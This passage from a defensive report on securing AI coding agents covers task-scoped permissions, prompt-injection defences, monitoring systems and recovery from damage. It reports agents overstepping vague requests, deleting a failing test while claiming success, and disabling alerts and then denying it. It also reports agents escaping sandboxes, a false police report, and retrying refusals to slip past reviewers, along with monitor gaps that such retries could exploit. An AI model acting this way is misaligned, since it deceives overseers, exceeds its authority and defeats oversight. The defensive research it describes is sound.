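A permission that made sense for one task can outlast it. When a Codex user permanently approves a command, Codex saves its opening words but not the task, the project or the reason for the approval, according to *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026). The approval then applies to commands that start with the same words in later sessions and other projects.

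*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, a system that withdraws an agent's temporary permissions during a task. Portico follows a written contract that lists the files the agent can use at the start, others it may request, the events that end the extra access, and the files and servers that remain off limits.

In one example, an agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file to another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests the second file, Portico checks the contract and issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and the kind of access granted. Once the tests pass, the handle stops working. Portico runs the tests itself, and the model's claim to have finished has no effect.

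Santos-Grueiro tested this mainly with the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B. In 17 scenarios where agents could reach tempting but forbidden resources, agents with a fixed list of allowed tools and paths broke the contract in 82% of runs, while agents with Portico never did. Portico's result is less impressive than it sounds because Portico enforced the same contract used to score the runs.

On 37 coding tasks, many of which required extra files, agents completed 161 of 185 runs (87%) with Portico and 180 (97%) with the fixed list. They completed only 21% when Portico couldn't grant extra access, so the ability to request more access recovered most of the lost work.

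To test expiry separately, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same rights at the same moments but never withdrew them. Agents finished all ten runs with each version. Afterwards, Portico blocked all ten attempts to reuse the temporary access, while the other version allowed them all. This confirms that expiry works but doesn't show how often it would prevent harm. On 14 tasks in real Python projects, agents stayed within the contract even with full access. In a further 42 runs on such projects, agents finished all 42 without expiry but only 31 with Portico, partly because some contracts ended access too early.

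Somebody also has to write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes. Portico controls only the tool calls that pass through it, so a test suite that opens files directly still needs a sandbox.

### CaMeL

An attacker can misuse a temporary permission while it is still valid. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in 2025, tries to prevent this by keeping outside text away from the model that decides what to do.

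Suppose a user asks a banking agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment:

1. A planning model gets only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the notice, extracts the new rent and updates the standing order.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notice and extracts the amount.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
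4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks whether the policy allows values from those sources to be used in that way.

An instruction in the notice can't add a payment to the plan, because the planning model never reads the notice. The instruction could still make the second model return the wrong amount, so CaMeL tracks the source of each value. A policy can then block a payment whose amount came from a file that strangers can edit.

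*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) notes that this protection made CaMeL use 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) and complete somewhat fewer tasks.

Coding is difficult for CaMeL because a useful plan depends on what the agent reads. In the dependency update, the planning model can't name the files to edit before the tests fail. It could write a loop that runs the tests and has the second model propose edits until they pass. But then the model that reads the untrusted release notes and error messages also writes the code, which the next test run executes. Untrusted data would influence nearly every edit, so a policy strict enough to offer much protection would block the work.

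Software documentation contains commands that the agent needs to run, so the agent can't treat every instruction in a README as an attack. Some designs separate planning from untrusted data, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that nobody has tested how well they work in software repositories.

### How much access a defence leaves open

Researchers usually test these systems by planting instructions and counting how many attacks succeed. This doesn't show much about a defence if the model ignores the instructions anyway, as with the 720 attacks on auto mode. Sharma and colleagues found that a standard attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, no longer worked on their agent even without a defence, so a defence that did nothing would have scored perfectly against it.

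Their tool, Ajar, instead tests the defence on calls that the agent never made. In AgentDojo's rent payment task, from the example above, the correct call changes standing order 7 to 1,200. A planted instruction tells the agent to use the same tool to redirect order 6 to the attacker's account. Ajar presents both calls to the defence, along with variations such as a wrong amount, an unrelated file or a tool that the task doesn't need.

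From AgentDojo's 97 tasks, Ajar generated 3,551 different calls. It weights the unneeded ones by how much harm they could do, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. The score is the total weight of the unneeded calls that the defence allowed, divided by the total weight of all unneeded calls. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making each defence's decisions:

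| Defence | Unneeded access left open | Tasks finished without the defence | Tasks finished with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant, which predicts the user's decision | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

For comparison, a list that allowed the right tools with any arguments left 35.5% open. A list of exact calls, written with knowledge of the correct solutions, left 0.2% open.

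The top four scores are too close to rank, since they changed when Sharma and colleagues repeated the test. The systems differ far more in how many tasks agents finished. Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount of access open, but the share of tasks finished was 37 percentage points higher with Progent. Revising the policy during the task seems to help. Without revisions, Progent left about 16% of access open and allowed roughly the same share of necessary calls. CaMeL's score is low partly because it refused 41% of the calls the agent was entitled to make for its tasks.

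Auto mode allowed nearly as much as a list of tool names did, but it is meant to block harmful actions, not to limit the agent to what the task needs. It also refused very few legitimate calls. The test put it at some disadvantage by showing it each call without the earlier steps.

These tasks involve banking, Slack, travel and office work, where the correct calls are known. AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 27% of Ajar's labels, and the rest depend on the rules that generated the calls. A coding version would be harder to build because many edits can make the same test pass.

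### Access by purpose

Sometimes the right permission depends on why a program is opening a file. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, a case study from September 2026, describes this problem in a research program whose hidden source files contain unpublished or licensed scientific models. The compiler may open these files, but their contents mustn't reach the agent's prompt.

The operating system can't easily distinguish the two uses, because the agent starts the compiler and both run under the same user account. A path rule that blocks the agent therefore also blocks the compiler. An exception for the compiler makes it a confused deputy again, since the agent can use it to get at the files.

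The case study considers fifteen routes by which the protected text could reach the agent. The permission rules and the sandbox both covered two of them, the sandbox alone covered seven, and the permission rules alone covered one. Neither covered the other five. These counts come mostly from documentation and reasoning, since only two of the routes were tried. Over five weeks, the number of deny rules grew from 14 to 586, but they still didn't cover every route.

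Coding agents lack a control that fits permissions to each task, which security researchers call purpose-based access control. A system can have each program declare its purpose, but an agent's declaration isn't reliable. It can assign each program a purpose in advance, but some programs, such as compilers, have several uses. It can also infer the purpose from what the program does, but this is hard to do accurately.

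A broker can partly solve this by keeping the protected files under a separate user account, building the code the agent submits, and returning a filtered result. But compiler errors often quote the line that caused them. If the broker removes those messages, the agent can't use them to repair its code. A person also has to maintain the build instructions, because an agent that could change them could make the broker reveal the files.

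### What strict limits cost in coding

Davidovich and colleagues measured how enforced limits affect coding agents. They tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each task. Under the strictest policy, agents had no administrator rights, could write only to a few folders, and could contact only the model's provider and a fixed list of 205 domains.

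Every combination completed fewer tasks and cost more under this policy. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21%. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by 18.0 points, and its cost rose by 16%. Each task was attempted only three times, so small differences between models mean little.

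The policy made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of this drop came from tasks whose published solution no longer worked under the policy. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company can therefore estimate how much a policy will reduce success before it runs any agents, by checking whether known solutions to typical tasks still work.

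The agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. Early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. Runs that hit the network block averaged 10.5 refused connections. In a closer study of two tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, nearly all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building software from source when a download failed. Nobody had told the agents about the policy and they saw only ordinary errors, so they weren't disobeying it.

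### How well agents judge their own limits

When a policy leaves access open, how it is used depends on the agent's judgement. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) test this judgement with AuthBench. Before starting work, a model gets the task and a view of the environment and has to specify which files it needs to read, write or execute. A model makes the same judgement when it writes a policy.

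Models also tend to use more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models did so in more than 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) finds that general safety training doesn't reliably prevent this, but that training aimed at the problem reduces it without making the models less capable.

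In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to vague requests. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release. The versions varied in how clearly they described the action and the target, and in how much damage a mistake could do. Agents ran without approval prompts, and a program checked what they had changed.

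| Harness and model | Did only what was intended | Overstepped | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

Agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Most of the requests were deliberately vague, and the models were small or are now dated, so current agents may do better on everyday requests.

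When the request named the exact target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted did only what the user intended. With the vaguest description, this fell to 8.6%, and 75.1% changed something the user hadn't meant to change. Higher stakes barely made the agents more cautious. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained and 64.0% when it could have affected a shared or live system.

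Agents seem to overstep less often when they can see that they lack permission than when they can't tell whether they have it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao, 2026) tested six models on office tasks that involved restricted actions. On 27 matched tasks, the models took the restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the available information showed that they lacked permission, and in 10.3% when that information was missing. Much of the difference came from four privacy tasks, but the result fits the finding by Qu and colleagues that Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user allowed.

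It may therefore help if a harness returns a message that a policy forbids the connection, instead of only a network error. The agent could then ask the user for access or stop, and might spend less time on workarounds. Davidovich and colleagues didn't test this.

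## What can monitoring catch, and what can be undone?

Even permissions that fit a task leave room for harm, because an agent that may edit tests can also ruin them. Approval prompts, sandboxes and model reviewers can stop an action before it runs. Monitoring means reading the record of the agent's work during or after the task. It detects an action too late to prevent it, but someone can still stop the agent before it does more and repair any damage that can be undone.

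Whether monitoring is enough depends mostly on how easily someone can reverse the agent's action. If the agent breaks a test during a dependency update, the user can restore the old version from git, so asking for approval before every edit would waste time. If the agent sends a saved key to a stranger's server, nobody can get it back, so the check has to happen before the key is sent.

| Action during the dependency update | How to reverse it | Is a later check enough? |
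|---|---|---|
| Editing a test that git tracks | Restore the last saved version | Yes |
| Deleting notes that git doesn't track | Restore a backup or snapshot | Only if a recent copy exists |
| Uploading a new branch to a private repository | Delete the branch | Usually, unless it contains a secret |
| Overwriting the history of a shared branch | Find a copy of the old history | Sometimes, but an earlier check is safer |
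| Running tests that wipe a production database | Restore a backup and lose the newest records | No |
| Sending customer data to an outside server | No way to reverse it | No |

A backup that expires after a week helps only if somebody notices the damage within that week, which doesn't always happen. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) mentions a false report that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, more than ten weeks later.

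Monitoring is most useful when harm builds up over many actions. The intrusion at Hugging Face took days, so an alert in the first few hours could have prevented most of it. Monitoring helps much less against a deletion that takes two minutes.

### What the logs contain

Codex can export its logs through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending records from different programs to one place. OpenAI lists the main events: the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, the use of MCP servers, and the network proxy's decisions to allow or block connections. A company can store these logs with its other security logs.

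Most companies already have software that records what programs do on their computers. OpenAI points out that these logs mostly cover events, such as a program starting, a file changing, or an attempt to connect to a server. They don't record why the agent acted or what the user wanted.

Suppose that during the dependency update, the security software reports that Codex opened a file of saved tokens and then connected to the code host. The user may have told Codex to use one of those tokens, Codex may have looked for a token on its own after the code host refused the upload, or it may have followed an instruction planted in the release notes. The security software's log looks the same in all three cases, but the security team should respond to each differently. Codex's own log can include the user's request, the refused upload and the text of the release notes, which is usually enough to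 tell the cases apart.

OpenAI has an AI agent do much of this work. When the security software flags something unusual that Codex did, the agent reads the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approvals and any relevant network decisions. The security team then uses the agent's analysis to separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from events that need a proper investigation. OpenAI gives no figures on how often the analysis is right.

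The triage agent also reads whatever an attacker has put in a tool result. Anthropic concluded that investigation tools are also open to attack after its credential exercise, when the working prompt ended up in a Slack channel that other agents could read. It therefore makes sense to give a triage agent read-only access, so that a planted instruction can distort its analysis but can't make the agent change anything.

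The same logs help administrators adjust the limits. OpenAI uses them to see which MCP servers its employees use and how often the network sandbox blocks a connection or requires approval. But prompts and command output can contain passwords and customer records, so the logs themselves need protection. Codex has a separate setting for logging prompts. OpenAI's published example turns it on, and leaving it off removes much of the log's advantage over an ordinary one.

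### Events that look normal or never reach the log

When a planted instruction causes a leak through an authorised connector, the log records an ordinary successful request. If the log also includes prompts and tool results, an investigator could find the planted text and see that the user never asked for the upload, so Anthropic's statement that there is "no after-the-fact signal to find" is a little too pessimistic in that case. But the investigator would first need a reason to examine that request among thousands of ordinary ones. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them.

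Virtual machines can hide an agent's activity from endpoint detection software, which many companies install to watch the programs on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. The virtual machine in Claude Cowork looks like a single program to this software, which can't inspect the files and commands inside. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic about this. Anthropic so far lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, and it acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

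Stronger isolation can make an agent harder to monitor. Commands in an operating-system sandbox still run as ordinary programs on the computer, so endpoint software can usually detect them. A company that builds its own virtual machines can install monitoring software inside them, but the company must then make sure the agent can't turn that software off.

An agent may interfere with monitoring without meaning any harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to the alerts. Logging and alerting are more reliable if they run under an account the agent can't control.

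### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it used a model to look for misbehaviour in its employees' coding agents. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and graded anything suspicious by severity. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system monitored tens of millions of records of agents at work over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams reviewed. Many of these alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden aim.

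The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, along with some they hadn't. This is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy to pass because employees can report only what they notice.

The alert count, fewer than one per 10,000 records, is a poor estimate of how often agents misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of sessions and severe attempts to evade monitoring in about another 2%. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. The two studies covered different agents and counted different things, so the difference in rates may mostly reflect what each monitor was set up to detect.

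Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, tested OpenAI's system as it stood in July and found gaps in its coverage. They estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. OpenAI's earlier figure of 99.9% was for coding traffic, so the two aren't directly comparable. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the flaws and is still working on one.

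OpenAI also acknowledges that these monitors weren't running on the cybersecurity tests in which the Hugging Face incident began, so they couldn't have caught it, however accurate they were.

OpenAI has since expanded the system, as it explains in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It now monitors all internal Codex traffic. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it also monitors every evaluation, every environment in which the models use tools, and every run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for good results. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes four layers, which use more computing power as a case looks more serious:

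| Layer | What it examines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes, which are small classifiers | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Suspicious cases go to the next layer, with a random 5% of the rest |
| Model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Signs of deception, unauthorised actions or cheating on a test lead to an investigation |
| Investigating agent | The agent's wider history, and the results of code it runs in isolation | It reconstructs the events and looks for signs of a security incident |
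| Automated investigation | The conversation compared with network logs, system records and past incidents | It decides whether to alert a person |

Internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer, which checks it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in the prompt. OpenAI is moving towards checking it at least every 30 minutes.

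The last layer can catch actions that a monitor would miss if it read only the conversation. For example, a test can contact a server without leaving a trace in the conversation, but the network log may still show the connection.

The most urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some automatically pause the work. Because of false alarms, only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at night. Alerts from most other work go out during office hours. OpenAI monitors all of its employees' coding agents, but it has turned off live alerts for internal Codex traffic, so nobody gets an immediate call if an agent does something dangerous. OpenAI says it is working on automatically pausing work when nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

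### How well does this monitoring work?

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI already knew what this attack looked like when it improved the monitors, so the monitors might take longer to detect an unfamiliar attack.

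A case from September is better evidence because it happened live. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

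Google DeepMind proposes measuring monitoring systems by how much activity they cover, how much misbehaviour they detect and how quickly someone responds. OpenAI has published a good deal about coverage and response times, but no detection rates. It says monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more misbehaviour than monitors based on two other GPT-5.6 models, partly because OpenAI had written the monitors' instructions with Sol in mind.

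According to Diario TI, Anthropic reviews records of internal use after the fact, using monitors weaker than the models they check. A different model may be less likely to share the agent's blind spots or to cover for it, but OpenAI's comparison suggests that a weaker one will also miss more. Anthropic checks only a 0.2% sample of some traffic, so a single bad conversation there will almost certainly go unreviewed. That traffic included unauthorised actions during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

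Google DeepMind used a prototype monitor to review about a million coding tasks. Most of the flagged events were misunderstandings or overeager actions, with no sign of hostile intent. This fits the incident records in the first section, where ordinary mistakes caused most of the known harm. A monitor that looks only for attackers or scheming would miss many of these mistakes.

OpenAI warns that its results may not apply elsewhere, since its agents mostly do AI research. Its other safeguards also block some actions, so it is harder to learn what the agents would have done without them. For outside users of its most capable models, a version of the system can pause a conversation for the user to review, and companies can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI's staff don't routinely review these cases.

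### Reading the reasoning or judging the actions

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read both this reasoning and the actions. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often stated their intentions openly. A model about to cheat on a coding task might write "Let's hack", and a second model could flag it.

In one of Zhang's cases, an agent had to convert a project's tests to a new format. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed one test that kept failing, then told the user that it had converted the tests, with a green tick beside the claim. A user who read only this summary would have been misled, but a monitor with access to the reasoning could have found the admission. The deletion was also in the record of file edits, but a monitor using only that record would have had to notice one missing test among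 many changes.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In an incident with Claude Mythos 5, METR found that Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't, probably because the model gave plausible justifications for its actions. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations from auto mode's reviewer for the same reason. METR's finding comes from only one incident, and the monitor missed about half of the actions even without the reasoning.

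Reading the reasoning therefore works best when the agent knows it is cutting a corner, as with the missing test. Judging the actions works better when the agent has concluded that a harmful step is fine. If the agent in the dependency update finds a second token and reasons that the user would surely want the pull request opened, a monitor that judges only the actions is more likely to flag the step. A company could run both monitors separately and investigate any case that either one flags, but it would have more false alarms to deal with.

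The reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI found that penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags its behaviour in training. Even so, it says newer models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

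Most companies that use coding agents will have to monitor them mainly through their actions. The Codex events that OpenAI lists for export, for example, don't include the model's private reasoning.

### Restoring files and data

Version control is the easiest way to recover from a bad edit. If the user makes a commit (a recorded version of the project) before the agent starts, they can later compare every tracked file with it and restore any of them. Git can't restore uncommitted work, and projects usually exclude some files from it, such as local databases and private settings. An agent that can write to the `.git` folder may also damage the history. A second copy on the code host helps, especially if the agent's account can't overwrite the main branch there.

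A separate working copy keeps the agent away from files that the user is editing. Git can create one as a worktree, a second folder with its own branch. Separate copies also let several agents work on the same project without overwriting each other's files. But worktrees share one history, so damage to it affects them all. A full clone avoids this by keeping its own history. Neither a worktree nor a clone separates the agent from the user's databases or saved logins.

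Snapshots record the state of a whole disk, container, virtual machine or database at one moment, so they include files that git ignores. The research system CAPER takes one before every shell command. Restoring a snapshot also removes any good changes made since then. That is a small loss in a test environment, but on a live shop it could erase an hour of customers' orders. A snapshot can't reverse anything the agent did on another computer.

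Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. The system hides a deleted file or database for a period such as 30 days before erasing it. Claude Cowork has a stricter option, which is to share a folder without giving permission to delete. A limit on deletion works best when older versions are also kept, since overwriting a file with an empty one can do the same damage as deleting it.

Backups need protection from the agent too. The agent that deleted 48,218 live files also deleted their stored history. Backups should be kept in a separate account whose credentials the agent can't reach. Some storage services can also prevent anyone from deleting a backup before a set date. Somebody should test the backup before it is needed rather than rely on the agent's assessment, which was wrong in the Replit incident.

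Restoring the data may leave the cause in place, such as an instruction planted in a CLAUDE.md file or, as Anthropic warns, in an agent's memory. Restoring a snapshot that already contains the instruction brings it back. The user should therefore check these files before letting the agent resume work.

### Leaks and other permanent harm

A leaked password or key is the easiest leak to deal with, because its owner can revoke it and create a new one. The owner should do this immediately, before working out how it leaked. Revoking it prevents further use but doesn't recover data that a thief has already copied.

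Git's history makes bad edits easy to reverse, but it makes some leaks worse because it also preserves secrets. If the agent commits a key and uploads the branch, deleting the file in a later commit leaves the key in the history. Deleting the branch may not help either, because colleagues may have downloaded it and the code host may keep old versions. The owner should therefore treat the key as stolen.

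Leaks of customer records, private messages and unpublished source code are harder to undo, because the company can't replace the exposed information, such as a customer's medical history. It can close the leak, warn the people affected and perhaps get a known recipient to delete the data, but it can't verify that no copies remain.

Some actions outside the company can't be undone, even when no secret leaks. A faulty package may already be running on other people's computers when its publisher withdraws it, and someone may act on an email before a correction arrives. After its models took several unintended actions like the false police report, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

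## What changes when agents run for days or delegate to other agents?

Most coding agents start when a user gives them a task and stop when they finish it. A persistent agent keeps running in the background. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs* describes how such an agent wakes at regular intervals, checks its task list, and either acts or waits for the next check. For example, a user could tell the agent to look for new releases every night, update the project's dependencies and have a pull request ready by morning.

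Approval prompts don't work while the user is asleep. Long runs and delegation also weaken safeguards that rely on a recent request, on someone remembering to revoke permissions, or on a single agent doing the work.

### How long agents run unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long turns last in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell to about 42 minutes, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

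Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, as does one that divides the work among subagents. The study also covers only interactive sessions, so it leaves out jobs that a script starts at night.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude worked nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which asked users to approve each command. Much of that increase must come from removing the prompts, so it doesn't mean that Claude takes on tasks nine times as long. OpenAI's figure for Codex is even larger. Trębacz and colleagues found that sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

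Some runs now last all night. An engineer at Nuro told Anthropic that an agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Work is also moving to the cloud, where it continues after the user closes the laptop. Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* reports that the average active Codex cloud thread now uses 3.7 times as many tokens per day as a local one, up from 0.8 times in the launch week in September. Tokens measure work rather than unsupervised time, but the trend fits the other figures.

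### What fails when the user is away

Claude often stops because it needs something from the user. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Anthropic found that 35% of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If nobody is there to answer at night, the agent has to guess or wait. Guessing is risky. In tests by Ji, Zhang and colleagues, when agents went ahead on deliberately vague requests, they overstepped in more than half of those runs.

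The request also gets out of date. Suppose the user sets up the nightly update on Monday, and on Wednesday the team freezes the code for a release. The agent still has instructions to upload a branch, so a model reviewer that compares the upload with those instructions will find that the user asked for it.

A long session makes this worse because the conversation no longer fits in the prompt. The harness in OpenAI's *Agents API*, a service for running agents in the cloud, summarises earlier work to save space. As can happen in Claude Code, the summary may omit a limit that the user mentioned on the first day, so the limit belongs in a permission rule or the sandbox settings. It also helps to give a standing task an end date, so that somebody has to decide whether it should continue.

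Finally, agents tend to keep their access rights after their work ends. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports on Arrakis Security's analysis of thousands of agents that its customers use. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days, but they still had their credentials and connections. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through a web address that didn't verify who was calling. Of all the agents, 19% used keys that never expire.

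These figures come from a security vendor and cover business agents in general, and some of the "dormant" agents may run only once a quarter. Still, the vendor's chief executive gives a plausible reason why nobody removes an unused agent: "in most companies nobody owns it". The nightly update agent could also be left without an owner if the project moves to another team and the agent keeps its token for the code host.

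### OpenAI's design for persistent agents

The best-known persistent agent is OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computer or server and command through apps such as WhatsApp or Slack. Mint's *OpenClaw* reports that OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, in February 2026 and that the project continues as an independent foundation. The research firm Gartner called OpenClaw's security risk "unacceptable". *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that agents of this kind are insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action, extensions and privileged access in one loop.

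OpenAI runs such agents itself, and in November 2026 it described a design with five parts. Each addresses a different failure:

| Part | Failure it mainly handles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted control-plane services | The agent changes its own limits, credentials or monitoring | Harm within the limits |
| Codex sandbox | A command damages other files or sends data out | Damage inside the workspace |
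| Auto-review | Nobody is there to answer an approval request | Wrong decisions and outdated requests |
| Agent identity | Rights outlast the task, or the agent's actions look like the user's | Misuse of rights the agent still has |
| Logging | Harm builds up over days and nobody notices | Actions that nobody can undo |

The control plane is the software that decides where an agent runs and what it can access. In many harnesses, one process holds the agent loop, the credentials and the shell. According to OpenClaw's documentation, putting this process in a virtual machine leaves everything inside the same boundary, so a command that takes over the process also gets the credentials. OpenClaw instead uses a trusted gateway separate from the place where commands run. Its policy code "fails closed", meaning it refuses an action if a check can't be completed. In July, Barbaste and colleagues still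 listed OpenClaw among the harnesses with no built-in isolation.

OpenAI's toolkit for building agents similarly keeps credentials out of the environment where the model's code runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026). The toolkit also stores the agent's progress outside the sandbox, so a new sandbox can continue from the last checkpoint if the old one is lost. This also helps security, because responders who suspect a problem can delete the sandbox without losing days of work.

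Monitoring should also be out of the agent's reach. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026), an OpenAI agent disabled security alerts, and three days later, in October, another removed a monitoring integration while adapting code to match a reference version. The second agent then denied removing it. No system stopped either run automatically, and OpenAI hasn't established why the agents did this. OpenAI's monitoring of Codex is harder to disable because it runs in the service that handles requests to the model, which the agent doesn't control directly.

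The Codex sandbox works without a user present, so it is as effective overnight as during the day. It also protects settings folders, which matters more for a persistent agent because a loosened limit would apply on every later night. When the agent asks to cross the sandbox's boundary, Auto-review decides in the user's place. OpenAI requires Auto-review for all internal use of Codex. Since the October incidents, OpenAI has also had it block attempts to disable monitoring.

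People who install OpenClaw themselves don't automatically get the same protection. OpenClaw can use Codex as its harness and send approval requests to Auto-review, but by default it runs unattended, and the operator has to turn on reviewed approvals. That default is convenient for a hobby project on a spare computer, but on a laptop with company logins it leaves out one of the two safeguards that could stop a bad command before it runs.

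Giving the agent its own identity lets responders cut off its access at night without locking out the programmer. Short-lived credentials help when people forget to revoke access, and Codex cloud can now use them, according to Punto Informatico. But if the system renews a credential automatically, the agent can keep its access indefinitely. Before each renewal, the system needs to check that the task is still open and that somebody still owns it.

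Logs let people trace an action back to the original request, which is harder to do from memory when the user made the request three weeks ago. Over that much time, secrets also tend to build up in the logs. OpenClaw now gives its agents references to secrets, to keep the secrets themselves out of prompts, logs and the agent's saved state.

### What should happen after a refusal

An unattended agent can't ask the user to overrule a refusal, so what it does next matters. In auto mode, Claude gets the refusal as an ordinary tool result, with Anthropic's instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. In OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex reached an acceptable solution by itself after more than half of Auto-review's denials. For example, if the reviewer blocks the agent from overwriting a shared branch, the agent can upload a new one.

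An agent that keeps trying may eventually get a dangerous action approved. Suppose the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test on real cases, and each attempt is independent. The agent would then succeed within 3 attempts 43% of the time and within 20 attempts 98% of the time. The real figures should be lower, since a reviewer that refuses one command will probably refuse a close variant. But there is good reason to expect agents to keep trying. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout observes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident searched for other routes when they met obstacles.

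This is why auto mode has limits of 3 denials in a row and 20 in a session. When there was no user to ask, Anthropic's original design ended the process at either limit. Claude Code now lets unattended runs continue. Codex still stops the turn after repeated denials, partly to discourage the agent from gaming the reviewer.

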